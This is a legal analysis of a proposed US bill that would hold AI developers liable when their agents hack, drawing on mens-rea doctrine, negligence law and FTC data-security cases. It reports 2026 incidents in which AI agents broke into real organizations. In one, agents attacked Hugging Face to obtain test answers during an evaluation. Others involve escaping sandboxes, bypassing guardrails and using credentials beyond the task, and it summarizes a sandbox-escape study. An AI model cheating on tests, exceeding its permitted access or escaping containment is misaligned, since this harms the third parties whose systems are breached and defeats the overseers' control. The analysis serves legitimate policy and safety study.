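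Ninth Circuit judges can take their definition of "reasonable cause to believe" from a model jury instruction, *12.15 Controlled Substance—Possession or Distribution of Listed Chemical*. It means knowing facts that would lead a reasonable person in the defendant's position to conclude that the chemical would be used to make a drug. Jurors must also consider the defendant's own knowledge and sophistication. This standard is very close to the Restatement's "reason to know".

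Other courts have been more demanding. According to Walker's *Policing Thought* (2008), the Eighth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits allowed an objective test, while the Tenth required something "akin to actual knowledge" (quoted in *United States v. Manjit Kaur*). Walker wanted the Supreme Court to adopt the Tenth Circuit's test, arguing that only a strict reading fits the purpose of requiring a guilty mind. If courts split the same way over the AI bill, a developer who had the facts but didn't realize what they meant could be guilty in California but not in Colorado.

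### Carelessness as a crime

The obvious objection to the developer rule is that it would send people to prison for carelessness. The Supreme Court has shown sympathy for that kind of objection. In *Elonis v. United States* (2015), a jury convicted a man who had posted violent messages on Facebook about his estranged wife and others. The jury had been told that it was enough if a reasonable person would foresee that readers would take the messages as threats. The Court reversed the conviction, explaining that a reasonable-person standard is familiar in tort law, but criminal law normally requires a defendant to be aware of some wrongdoing.

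The U.S. Supreme Court returned to this point in *Ruan v. United States* (2022), which concerned two doctors convicted of prescribing drugs without proper authority. The government proposed asking whether each doctor had made an objectively reasonable effort to prescribe properly. The Court rejected that test because it would make guilt depend on the mental state of a hypothetical reasonable doctor rather than that of the accused.

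Neither *Elonis* nor *Ruan* prevents Congress from using the words "reason to know". The threats statute in *Elonis* did not specify a mental state, and the drug statute in *Ruan* used "knowingly or intentionally". In both cases the justices were interpreting what Congress had meant, and they began by presuming that it wants proof of a guilty mind. When Congress has explicitly chosen a lower standard, as in the wiretap and chemical laws, appeals courts have enforced it. A defendant named Johal argued that the chemical law convicted people without proof of criminal intent. The Ninth Circuit, following its decision in *United States v. Manjit Kaur* (2004), answered that the law does require a guilty mind, as Congress defined it.

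That answer works for the wording, but the developer rule has a weakness that the older laws do not. A wiretap seller has reason to know the fact that makes the sale wrong, as does a pharmacist who has cause to believe that a customer will make methamphetamine. Building an agent that can hack is not wrong in itself. Security firms do it deliberately, and a model that is very good at programming will be able to hack to some extent whether or not anyone wants it to. The developer's wrong is failing to provide reasonable safeguards, and the summary attaches no mental state to that failure.

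*Ruan* could make the rule much harder to enforce than its sponsors intend. The Court applied the statute's mental state to the clause about authorization because that clause separated lawful prescribing from crime. It also cited the severe penalties, the vagueness of the rules on proper prescribing, and the danger of deterring doctors from legitimate treatment. These considerations would all apply to "reasonable safeguards", so a judge might well conclude that prosecutors must prove the developer knew its safeguards were inadequate, or at least consciously disregarded the risk.

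Congress could settle this by stating in the Act's text which mental state applies to missing safeguards. It could make ordinary negligence a crime, as the Clean Water Act does for some discharges of pollution, but a first negligent offense under that law carries at most a year in prison. Hawley promised higher criminal penalties in his op-ed, and Murphy spoke of prison for the heads of AI companies. The longer the sentence, the less willing judges will be to accept negligence as enough. Requiring recklessness for criminal charges and negligence for civil suits would be safer.

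### An agent that can hack and an agent that will

The common law on dogs also uses the phrase "reason to know". An owner who knows or has reason to know that a dog is abnormally dangerous is strictly liable when it bites someone. Lawyers sometimes call this the one-bite rule, because an owner often learns of the danger from the first bite. The knowledge must be about the dog's temperament, so knowing that it is physically able to bite is not enough.

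The developer rule, as summarized, depends on whether the developer had reason to know that the agent can hack, regardless of whether it does so only on request or also unprompted. The chemical law is narrower in this respect. Congress required cause to believe that pseudoephedrine would be turned into methamphetamine, because every pharmacist knows that it can be.

A developer might know any of several things about an agent:

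- It can break into a computer when someone tells it to.
- It sometimes breaks into computers without being told to, for example because that is the quickest way to finish a task.
- It is likely to do so in a particular setting, such as a difficult test with a route to the internet.

The Hugging Face breach shows the difference between knowing that an agent can hack and foreseeing how it will use that ability. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that OpenAI's models attacked the company to get at answer sheets during an evaluation of their offensive hacking skills. Since OpenAI was testing those skills, it can hardly have been surprised that the models had them. It says it did not foresee that they would cheat on the test by attacking a real company. It later attributed this to "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", in a statement that Dickinson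 Wright quotes.

Under the summary's wording, OpenAI's surprise would not be a defense on the knowledge element. It might still help OpenAI argue that its safeguards were reasonable, because reasonableness depends partly on which dangers a developer could foresee. A developer who has seen an agent break in unprompted has to plan for that danger as well as for criminal customers.

Congress could instead require reason to know that the agent was likely to hack without permission. This would be fairer to developers of ordinary coding agents, but it would also give companies a much better chance of escaping liability for a new kind of accident. It would also fit badly with misuse, where the agent does what a criminal has asked. On balance, the broader "can hack" wording seems preferable for civil suits, provided that the safeguards element is a real test, but the case for it is weaker for criminal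 charges.

### How developers find out what an agent can do

Developers measure hacking ability with capability evaluations. One common design is the capture-the-flag exercise, borrowed from competitions for human hackers. The evaluator hides a short piece of text, the flag, inside a deliberately vulnerable program or server, and the model succeeds if it retrieves the flag. The score is the share of exercises solved. A harder design, the cyber range, simulates a whole company network. The agent must find a way in, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and reach a target, and the evaluator records how far it gets.

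A high score on a hacking test is strong evidence that an agent can hack, but a low score is weaker evidence that it can't, because the tester may have allowed too few attempts, given the model poor tools, or left in place the safety training that makes it refuse. A developer who relies on a low score from a low-effort test might still have reason to know that the agent can hack, particularly if outsiders got better results from the same model.

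Test reports are useful to a court mainly because they are dated, so they show what the developer knew and when. A developer that publishes a high score, or circulates one among its managers, has largely conceded the knowledge element for that model.

Developers of the leading models of 2026 have little room to dispute that they know their agents can hack. In an account published by his office, Rep. Ted Lieu described Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as such advanced hackers that the Commerce Department used export-control powers to restrict access to them. A developer whose model the government has restricted for that reason cannot claim ignorance. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Hawley's subcommittee that agents can now complete tasks that take human experts days. Those tasks are not limited to hacking, but the skills they require overlap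 heavily with it (Krishnan, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, 2026).

Break-ins outside the laboratory are even better evidence that an agent can hack. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all attacked real organizations. Even an unsophisticated attack counts, because the summary sets no minimum level of sophistication.

Almost every developer of a leading model will meet the knowledge element, so cases against them will depend on their safeguards. The element will matter mainly for developers of smaller or older models and for companies that build on another company's model. If Congress wanted the element to exclude more developers, it could set a threshold, such as the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help. It would then have to specify who measures this and how, and revise the threshold as models improve.

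### The incidents of 2026

After the first disclosure, others followed quickly. The table lists the incidents in the order in which the public learned of a developer's involvement, not the order in which they occurred.

| Disclosure | Developer | Incident |
|---|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI | Agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation |
| Between July 21 and August 5 | Anthropic | Models attacked three organizations during cybersecurity evaluations |
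| August 5 | Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's systems during a test run by Irregular |
| September | OpenAI | Agents accessed Census Bureau and SEC data and tried to hack an Education Department website |
| September | OpenAI | An agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June |
| By November 9 | OpenAI, according to independent researchers | Agents attacked RubyGems, a registry of software packages, in May |

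The entry on US agencies comes from a September headline in Nextgov/FCW, the outlet that published Graham's article. Dickinson Wright describes attempted hacks of the SEC and the Commerce Department, which includes the Census Bureau, so accounts differ on how far the agents got. The June date for the Australian breach comes from Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which adds that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September.

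The RubyGems attack is the least certain entry. It involved hundreds of packages and forced the registry to pause new signups. According to Dickinson Wright, researchers linked it to a swarm of OpenAI agents because some package names contained "oai" and the code looked machine-written. OpenAI has said it is investigating. Package names are easy to fake, so this evidence suggests a link but does not prove it.

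Some reported activity falls short of a break-in. For example, agents scanned the United Nations website more than 16,500 times, which is the online equivalent of trying door handles. OpenAI says its agents used exposed credentials to get past access controls and injected commands into databases, and that it has notified "dozens of third parties". Florida's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that by late September developers were looking into tens of thousands of cases of agents bypassing guardrails, escaping sandboxes and similar behavior. That figure mixes serious intrusions with much milder misconduct.

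### Can anyone still plead surprise?

OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach "unprecedented", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). By August 6, Rep. Ted Lieu was concerned about "ongoing" hacks, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). Elimu Kajunju's argument to Johnson that only the first company could plead ignorance depends on this order of events.

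The timeline supports this only in part. Anthropic and Meta were the second and third to disclose, but their incidents may not have been the second and third to happen. According to Irregular, the same fault caused both incidents, and both models may well have broken in before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. A company cannot learn from another company's incident before it is disclosed, so the date that matters is July 21, when OpenAI disclosed, not the date of the earliest hack.

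OpenAI's position is more awkward than Kajunju's argument suggests. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) counted 19 published cases of misbehavior by the company's agents by mid-October, most of them from May or June. If OpenAI's staff knew about some of the intrusions at the time, the July breach was not its first warning. If the evidence was in logs nobody had read, a court would have to decide whether the company "had" the information. Under the Restatement's approach it probably did not, because reading the logs would have been further investigation. The outcome would be different if an automated monitor had sent an alert and an employee had ignored it.

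Kajunju is also right, up to a point, to treat one company's accident as a warning to others. When OpenAI's agents break into a company to find test answers, every laboratory training similar models has reason to suspect that its own agents could do the same. A startup whose agent runs on a small model has less reason to suspect this. The Ninth Circuit's instruction to consider the defendant's sophistication would help courts distinguish these cases.

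The developer rule does not depend on the argument, though, because even the first company had reason to know that its agents could hack. The Constitution also forbids retroactive criminal laws, so prosecutors could apply the rule only to conduct after its enactment, and by then every serious developer will have read about Hugging Face. Surprise might still reduce a developer's blame for a truly new kind of attack, but it would do so under the safeguards element.

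### The incentive not to test

A rule that punishes developers for what they have reason to know gives them an incentive to learn less about their agents. Consider two small companies that adapt the same obscure open-weight model. One pays for a capability evaluation and learns that its agent can break into corporate networks. The other skips the evaluation to save money. If both agents later hack a hospital, the evaluation becomes the best evidence against the careful company, while the other company can argue that it had no information from which to infer that its agent could hack. That argument could succeed under the Restatement's definition.

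The doctrine of willful blindness, which treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge, offers a partial answer. The leading case is *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). A Hong Kong company had copied a French firm's deep fryer, choosing a model sold abroad that carried no US patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court held that a defendant is willfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

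This doctrine would apply to an executive who cancels a hacking test because the early results look bad, or who tells the evaluators not to put their findings in writing. It would not apply to a company that never thought about testing or considered it too expensive, because the Court said explicitly that indifference to a known risk is not enough. Developers who neglect testing are probably more common than those who deliberately avoid the results.

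"Reason to know" covers more developers than actual knowledge does, because a developer can have evidence that its agent can hack without running a test. It may know that the underlying model did well in someone else's evaluation, that the agent writes and runs complicated code, or that similar agents have hacked people. For a large laboratory in late 2026, refusing to test would only make it look worse. The temptation to avoid testing exists mainly for companies that modify little-known models, and it will shrink as information about those models spreads.

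The more serious problem is with other kinds of testing. A large developer gains little by not knowing what its agent can do, but it could gain a good deal by not knowing how often its monitoring fails. If an internal study finds that a monitor misses three attacks in ten, and the company releases the agent while it works on a fix, a prosecutor would make that study the center of the case. Lawyers may therefore advise engineers to run fewer such studies, or to route them through the legal department in the hope of keeping them confidential, and either would make agents more dangerous.

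Congress could reduce this effect in several ways. It could replace "reason to know" with "should have known," which would remove the advantage of ignorance because a developer would be liable for what a reasonable test would have shown. That would create a rule of pure negligence, which raises objections in criminal law, so the change would be better confined to civil suits. Congress could also state that adequate testing is one of the reasonable safeguards, but this would not be enough on its own, because the duty to have safeguards begins only when the developer has reason to know of the danger. Congress could avoid this circularity by directly requiring developers to test any agent above a certain level of general ability.

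The law could also give honest testing limited protection. Federal courts already exclude evidence of repairs made after an accident when a plaintiff offers it to prove negligence, so that defendants aren't afraid to make them. A similar rule could stop prosecutors from using a safeguard test against a developer who acted promptly on the results. It should not protect a developer who found a serious flaw and didn't fix it.

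Painter asked the senators for more public information about what models can do, how well safeguards work and what goes wrong. The developer rule alone would discourage companies from sharing this information, because each disclosure could help convict them. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu introduced with Representative Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve forensic records, including the model's weights. Combining a reporting duty like this with the Hawley-Murphy bill would leave developers less freedom to stay quiet, though it would not make them look for undiscovered problems.

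## How the law decides whether safeguards are reasonable

Most cases against the leading laboratories would depend on whether their safeguards were reasonable, but MeriTalk's account of the bill does not define "reasonable safeguards". If the final text doesn't either, courts will probably turn to negligence law. As Keith explains, a negligence claim generally requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, and a recognized injury caused by that failure. Courts have long experience deciding which precautions are reasonable, though mostly in cases about much simpler machines.

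### The Carroll Towing formula

The best-known test comes from an accident in New York Harbor. In January 1944, six barges broke loose from a Manhattan pier after a tug's crew had adjusted their lines. One, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in the barge's hull. Two tugs with pumps came to help and could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking, and it sank with its cargo of flour. The bargee, whose job was to look after the barge, had gone ashore the evening before the accident.

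In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for leaving her unattended. He reviewed a century of similar cases and found no general rule. The owner's duty, he explained, depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who skips a precaution is negligent if

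B < P × L

What is reasonable depends on the circumstances. An unattended barge is more dangerous in a storm or a crowded harbor, but a bargee must be able to go ashore sometimes. The court held only that this owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours in a busy wartime harbor, unless the bargee had a good excuse for being away. This bargee had no such excuse and had made up a story to explain his absence.

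A developer's duty would vary with what the agent can do and what it is being used for. An agent that can break into well-defended networks needs stronger safeguards than one that can barely run a public hacking tool. A given agent needs stronger containment during a hacking test than while it sorts invoices.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that isolating a laboratory's test network from the internet costs $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a breach from 5% to 1%. Whether the law requires isolation then depends on how much damage a breach would do.

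| Loss from a breach | Expected yearly loss without isolation | Expected yearly loss with isolation | Yearly saving | Required at a cost of $2 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $1 million | $0.2 million | $0.8 million | No |
| $50 million | $2.5 million | $0.5 million | $2 million | Break-even |
| $100 million | $5 million | $1 million | $4 million | Yes |

The cost of a safeguard should be compared with the harm it prevents, not with the total harm the developer might cause. If isolation cut the annual chance of a $100 million breach only from 5% to 4%, it would reduce the expected loss from $5 million a year to $4 million. Isolation would not be worth $2 million, because it would save only $1 million.

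Safeguards can also substitute for one another. Once the laboratory has isolated its network, even a perfect monitor could remove only the remaining 1% annual risk of a breach. If a breach would cost $100 million, removing that risk is worth $1 million a year, so the law would not require a monitor costing $2 million. Without isolation, the same monitor would be well worth buying. A court therefore has to consider the other safeguards when it judges a missing one, and a developer's safeguards can be reasonable even if some risk remains.

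The loss includes harm to everyone, not just to the developer. Negligence law exists largely to account for harm to others, because a laboratory doesn't automatically pay to clean up another company's servers. The burden includes the money a developer spends on a safeguard and also the help that people defending their own networks lose if the safeguard makes a model refuse their requests.

*Carroll Towing* also shows how to treat a safeguard that would have prevented only part of the damage. The court thought the bargee's absence did not cause the collision, because the tug's crew would have ignored him if he had objected to how they tied the lines. But if he had been aboard, he could have called for help before the barge sank. The barge's owner therefore recovered in full for the collision but only two thirds of the damages for the sinking. A court could similarly divide the damage from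 an agent's attack. For example, an alarm that would have stopped an agent an hour after it broke in would have prevented only the damage the agent did after that hour.

### Unknown odds and enormous losses

Judges and juries rarely do this arithmetic. Hand conceded in *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949) that a quantitative test is hard to apply to things that have no common measure. The formula mainly helps organize an argument, and it is harder to apply to AI agents than to barges.

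The probability of a breach is hard to estimate. The incidents of 2026 give a rough count of break-ins, but outsiders don't know how many test runs took place without one. Models also change so quickly that last year's rate may be a poor guide to this year's. Suppose two experts agree that isolation would remove four fifths of the risk, but one puts the yearly chance of a breach without it at 1% and the other at 20%. If a breach would cost $100 million, isolation saves an average of $0.8 million a year by the first estimate and $16 million by the second. Both experts could be honest, and the verdict would depend on which one the jury believed. Jurors who have just heard about a breach may also find it hard to accept that the chance was only 1%.

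Insurers have a similar problem. Speakers at the panel Keith covered said AI risks are difficult to price because the technology is changing fast and different companies' systems may share vulnerabilities. A shared vulnerability also makes the possible loss larger, since attackers could hit many victims at once.

Very large losses cause a different problem. Hawley has talked about agents crashing a hospital emergency room or shutting down a bank. Suppose the worst case would cost $50 billion. A $2 million safeguard is worth buying if it cuts the yearly chance of that disaster by 1 in 10,000, because it saves an expected $5 million a year. If it cuts the chance by 1 in 100,000, it saves only $500,000. Nobody can reliably tell these probabilities apart for an event that has never happened. A prosecutor who imagines a bad enough disaster can make almost any precaution look mandatory, including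 never releasing the agent.

Tort law counts only foreseeable harm. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts refers to the foreseeable likelihood and severity of harm, so a court should use the odds that a reasonable developer would have estimated beforehand. This rules out wild speculation, but it doesn't settle honest disagreement between experts.

The formula works much better when a safeguard is very cheap. If it costs $1,000 to check whether a test machine can reach the internet, and a breach would cost $10 million, the check is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of a breach by more than 1 in 10,000. The experts can differ widely on the size of that reduction and still agree that the developer should have checked. Prosecutors would therefore be wise to build their cases on cheap precautions that a developer skipped.

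### When every laboratory has the same weakness

A developer accused of poor safeguards will reply that its competitors use the same safeguards. Hand addressed this defense in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), fifteen years before *Carroll Towing*.

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when they ran into a gale off New Jersey. Each tug lost a barge. The weather bureau broadcast forecasts twice a day, and the tugs could have sheltered behind the Delaware Breakwater if they had heard the latest one. Their radios, which belonged to the masters personally, were not working. Only one company on the coast supplied its tugs with radios.

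Hand held that the tugs should have had working radios because a suitable radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and the crews had no other way to get the warning. He accepted that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He said courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

The evidence that radios would have helped was unusually good. Four other tows had taken shelter the previous afternoon, partly because of the morning forecast, and the *Montrose*'s master testified that he would have taken shelter too if he had received a report like the evening one. A victim of an AI agent would want similar evidence, such as logs showing that another laboratory's monitor had caught the same kind of attack.

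The decision means that AI companies cannot escape liability just because they are all equally careless. Suppose every laboratory leaves its test agents a partly open connection to the internet because restricting it properly would take an extra week. If a court thinks the safeguard is worth the delay, every laboratory is negligent. The case is easier still if one laboratory has already fixed the problem, so a careful laboratory can in practice raise the legal standard for its competitors. Hand wrote that when some tug owners had thought a device necessary, the court could at least say that they were right and the others too slack.

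This would suit Hawley, who told the September hearing that AI companies should not write their own regulations. Companies could still agree on safety standards, but a court applying *The T.J. Hooper* would treat them only as evidence of what is reasonable.

Liability is harder to determine when no laboratory knows how to fix the weakness. Hawthorne (2026) reports that leaders of prominent AI companies have said even the most sophisticated safeguards may not stop agents from taking unauthorized actions. Hand was writing about devices that were available, and a company is not negligent for failing to install something that nobody has invented.

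But the executives' admission could also hurt their companies. If the best safeguards still leave a substantial risk, a developer can give the agent less access or not run it at all. The burden of doing so is the value of the work the agent would otherwise have done. That value might be small for a single hacking test with a live internet connection, because the laboratory could usually run the test offline. It would be very large for a coding assistant with millions of users. It might therefore be unreasonable to run the test with a weakness that every laboratory shares, but reasonable to offer the assistant with the same weakness.

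### Lessons from data security

The closest precedents are cases about companies that failed to protect their customers' data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brings many of these cases under its power to stop unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. This test is close to Hand's formula. However, a company with poor data security is itself a victim of the hacker, whereas under the developer rule the company's own product does the hacking. That should make courts less sympathetic to the developer.

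Hackers broke into the computers of Wyndham, a hotel company, three times in 2008 and 2009. They stole information on hundreds of thousands of consumers, leading to $10.6 million in fraudulent charges, according to Justia's *Fed. Trade Comm'n v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp* (2015). The FTC sued, and Wyndham argued that it had no fair notice of which security measures the law required because the FTC had never issued a rule listing them.

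The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument. It held that Wyndham needed fair notice only of what the statute meant, and that the statute required companies to weigh the probability and size of the harm against the cost of better security. The judges accepted that some cases would be borderline but said that companies are not entitled to a rule precise enough to eliminate them.

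On the FTC's allegations, Wyndham was far from a borderline case. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had no firewalls at critical points in its network, rather than weak ones, had left some files of customer data unencrypted, and had let some users keep factory-set passwords. The court thought that after the second attack, if not before, Wyndham should have realized that its security might be unlawful. The FTC had also published a guidebook that advised against many of these practices and had filed complaints against other companies over similar ones.

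In a civil case, a developer would have trouble arguing, as Wyndham did, that it lacked fair notice of what the law required, especially if its laboratory had no monitoring or had already suffered two break-outs of the same kind. But the Third Circuit did not rule on whether Wyndham's security was unfair, and it required relatively little notice partly because the FTC's statute was civil.

LabMD, a small medical laboratory, had more success against the FTC three years later. According to Inside Privacy's *Eleventh Circuit LabMD Decision Potentially Limits FTC's Remedial Powers*, an employee had exposed consumers' personal information by installing a file-sharing program on her work computer, against company policy. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a comprehensive security program. According to National Law Review's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FTC LabMD Order, Does Not Challenge FTC Authority*,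 the order's terms included assessing risks, overseeing vendors, and designing "reasonable safeguards to control identified risks". The Hawley-Murphy bill uses almost the same wording as that last requirement.

The Eleventh Circuit threw out the order. It assumed that LabMD's poor security was an unfair practice, but objected that the order prohibited no specific conduct and instead required LabMD to rebuild its whole security program to meet an "indeterminable standard of reasonableness". The Washington Legal Foundation (2018), a pro-business advocacy group, explains that the FTC would have needed clear and convincing evidence to prove that LabMD had violated the order, and that the court thought "reasonableness" was too vague to be proved that way.

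The two decisions can be reconciled because they addressed different questions. *Wyndham* concerned whether a company could be liable for what it had already done, while *LabMD* concerned whether a court could enforce an order about what a company must do from then on. A company that violates a court order can be held in contempt, so the order has to be specific. Otherwise the FTC and the company would return to court over every new security decision, and the judge would end up running the company's security program.

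*LabMD* is therefore most relevant to the bill's injunction power. An injunction that only required a laboratory to "implement reasonable safeguards" would probably fail in the Eleventh Circuit. An order to disconnect particular test machines from the internet, or to have a person review certain alerts within an hour, would be much more likely to survive. According to Inside Privacy, the opinion suggests that the FTC could have written a sufficiently specific order against LabMD.

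Defendants in criminal cases will also cite *LabMD*. They will argue that if nobody can prove unreasonableness by clear and convincing evidence, nobody can prove it beyond a reasonable doubt, which is a higher standard. This argument seems weak because a criminal jury considers the safeguards a developer actually had on a particular date, and juries already decide whether drivers and doctors were careless enough to be guilty of manslaughter.

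### Defining "reasonable" in advance

Congress could avoid some of these disputes by specifying what it requires. Only some of the bills Hawley has sponsored do this. His AI LEAD Act, as Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) quotes it, makes developers liable for "failure to exercise reasonable care", which leaves courts to decide most of what reasonable care requires.

The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) is more specific. It would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to check users' ages with a "reasonable age verification measure". Senator Hawley introduced the bill with Murphy among the cosponsors, and the Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously in April 2026, according to Hawley's office in *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026).

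The original version defined this as a government-issued ID or any other commercially reasonable method that reliably and accurately identifies adults. The committee's version gives more examples, including age information from a bank account, a phone's operating system or an app store. It still allows any other commercially reasonable method that can determine whether someone is an adult. Under both versions, just asking for a birth date is not enough. A company may hire another firm to check ages but remains liable if the checks fall short.

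The sponsors could use the same structure for hacking by listing some acceptable safeguards, allowing others that work equally well, and stating that instructing an agent not to hack is not enough on its own. The rule on outside firms would also be useful, because it would stop a laboratory from blaming everything on an evaluator that misconfigured a test.

The comparison with age verification is limited. Age verification has one purpose, finding out whether a user is an adult, and a company can measure how often it gets the answer wrong. Safeguards against hacking have to work for many kinds of agents and against attacks nobody has seen yet. A list of safeguards that suits a large laboratory might be useless or ruinous for a startup. A definition could therefore set a minimum and remove some easy excuses, but a court would still have to decide whether a developer should have done more.

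The GUARD Act, which Hawley and Murphy have already backed, also separates its criminal offenses from its rules on reasonable measures. Under the committee's version, a company commits a crime if it makes a chatbot publicly available while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that the chatbot does certain things, such as inducing minors to kill themselves. The original version enforced the age checks only with civil penalties and other civil remedies.

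Ohio instead rewards companies that follow an established security framework. *Chapter 1354* of the Ohio Revised Code gives them a defense to tort claims that a lack of reasonable security controls led to a data breach. To qualify under *Section 1354.02*, a company must have and comply with a written security program that reasonably conforms to a recognized framework. The law took effect in November 2018 and names ten frameworks, according to *Promoting Better Cybersecurity*, an analysis of the act.

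A safe harbor like this gives companies a clear target in advance, but it is less clear whether a company has met it. Vorys' *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation* points out that many frameworks have no standard certification process, including those from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. A company may therefore find it difficult to prove that it conforms. Whether a company "reasonably conforms" also still depends on what "reasonable" means, which the law was meant to clarify, although it is easier to compare a program with a written framework than with an imaginary careful company.

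The larger drawback is that a safe harbor partly reverses *The T.J. Hooper*, because a company that follows the framework wins even if the whole industry has missed something obvious. Ohio reduces this problem by requiring conformity with a framework's current version, but AI agents may develop faster than any committee can revise its framework. Congress could instead treat conformity as strong evidence of reasonable safeguards, and withdraw that benefit from a developer who knew of a serious danger the framework did not cover.

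Congress would also need frameworks written for agents. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a House bill from September 2026, would direct NIST to write security guidelines for agents within a year, according to Forkast. A safe harbor could then refer to those guidelines.

### Can a crime depend on what is reasonable?

The Constitution forbids the government from punishing people under a law so vague that ordinary people cannot tell what it prohibits, or so lacking in standards that it encourages arbitrary enforcement. A developer facing prison would probably raise both objections. An engineer might read everything available, install safeguards that seemed sensible, and still be found guilty because the jury would have preferred a different design.

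The best precedent for this objection is *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery Co.* (1921). A federal law made it a crime to charge an "unjust or unreasonable" price for necessities, and prosecutors accused a grocer of charging too much for sugar. The Supreme Court struck down that part of the law because it set no ascertainable standard of guilt.

The standard reply comes from *Nash v. United States* (1913), a U.S. Supreme Court case about the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law. Courts had interpreted the Act to prohibit only unreasonable restraints of trade. The defendants complained that an honest businessman could go to prison because "a jury of less competent men" disagreed with his judgment. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes answered that the law is full of cases in which someone's fate depends on correctly estimating "some matter of degree". He gave the example of homicide, where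 whether a killing is murder, manslaughter or an accident can depend on how dangerous the act was, given what the killer knew.

The Court still accepts this reasoning. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), quoted in Syfert's *Nash v. United States*, it said it did not doubt laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real-world conduct. But it struck down a sentencing provision that required judges to imagine how people ordinarily commit a crime and then estimate the risk. The developer rule is closer to what the Court approved, because a jury would judge what a real developer did with a real agent.

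A court would therefore probably not strike down the whole rule. "Reasonable safeguards" has a clearer meaning in negligence law than "unreasonable price" had in 1921, because Hand's formula at least identifies what a developer has to weigh. Courts also generally judge vagueness by the defendant's own conduct, so a developer who installed no safeguards could not escape liability by arguing that the law would be unclear for someone who had installed several.

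The objection is stronger in close cases. Holmes mentioned that the defendants in *Nash* risked only a fine or a short prison term, while Murphy has talked about prison for the heads of AI companies. Businesses in 1913 could also consult earlier cases on restraints of trade, whereas no court has yet decided what safeguards an AI agent needs. *Wyndham* is little help to prosecutors here because it concerned a civil law.

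Requiring recklessness for criminal charges would also remove much of this difficulty. The Supreme Court has said that a mental-state requirement can reduce a law's vagueness, especially about whether defendants had notice that their conduct was illegal. A developer who knowingly takes an unjustified risk has little basis for claiming it lacked that notice.

A recklessness requirement does less to prevent arbitrary enforcement. If every laboratory knows about the same weakness, prosecutors could charge any of them, and might choose one because it had annoyed the administration. *Wyndham* doesn't settle this question because the company barely raised it. A statutory list of minimum safeguards would narrow prosecutors' choice. The Justice Department could also publish a charging policy, as it has for the CFAA, but a later administration could withdraw it.

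## Safeguards against hacking by agents and how well they work

Whether a developer should have paid for a safeguard depends on how much hacking it would have prevented. Laboratories have begun to publish measurements that help estimate this. Many of the most detailed figures come from Anthropic's tests of its own models, so some caution is warranted, but they are much better than guesswork.

Some safeguards work against only one of the two risks, misuse by customers and unprompted hacking by agents, while others help with both.

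### Training the model

Laboratories train models partly by showing them good answers and partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. Training can teach a model to refuse a criminal's request. It can also teach a model to stop at the limits of its task, which makes unprompted hacking less likely.

In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, Anthropic researchers O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) tested whether Claude models would stay inside a sandbox they could leave. They gave the models routine maintenance jobs in 26 deliberately weakened sandboxes. Each had a misconfiguration or publicly known flaw that was easy to find, because the test measured willingness to leave rather than skill. The researchers left bait outside the sandbox that would help with the job, such as a password, a file or an imitation internet service.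 Many of the jobs were impossible without it. The prompts stressed urgency or asked for a thorough search, but none gave permission to leave, according to Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026). A second, stronger sandbox surrounded the first to prevent real damage.

Anthropic's newest models did far better than their predecessors. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2, released in November, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The Siren post also gives a narrower count of only those uses of the bait that no reasonable reading of the task would allow.

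| Model | Used outside credentials or files | Used the bait with no reasonable justification |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 12.7% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 0.6–1.6% |

(Anthropic's range of 0.6% to 1.6% covers these three newer models and a fourth, Haiku 5.5.)

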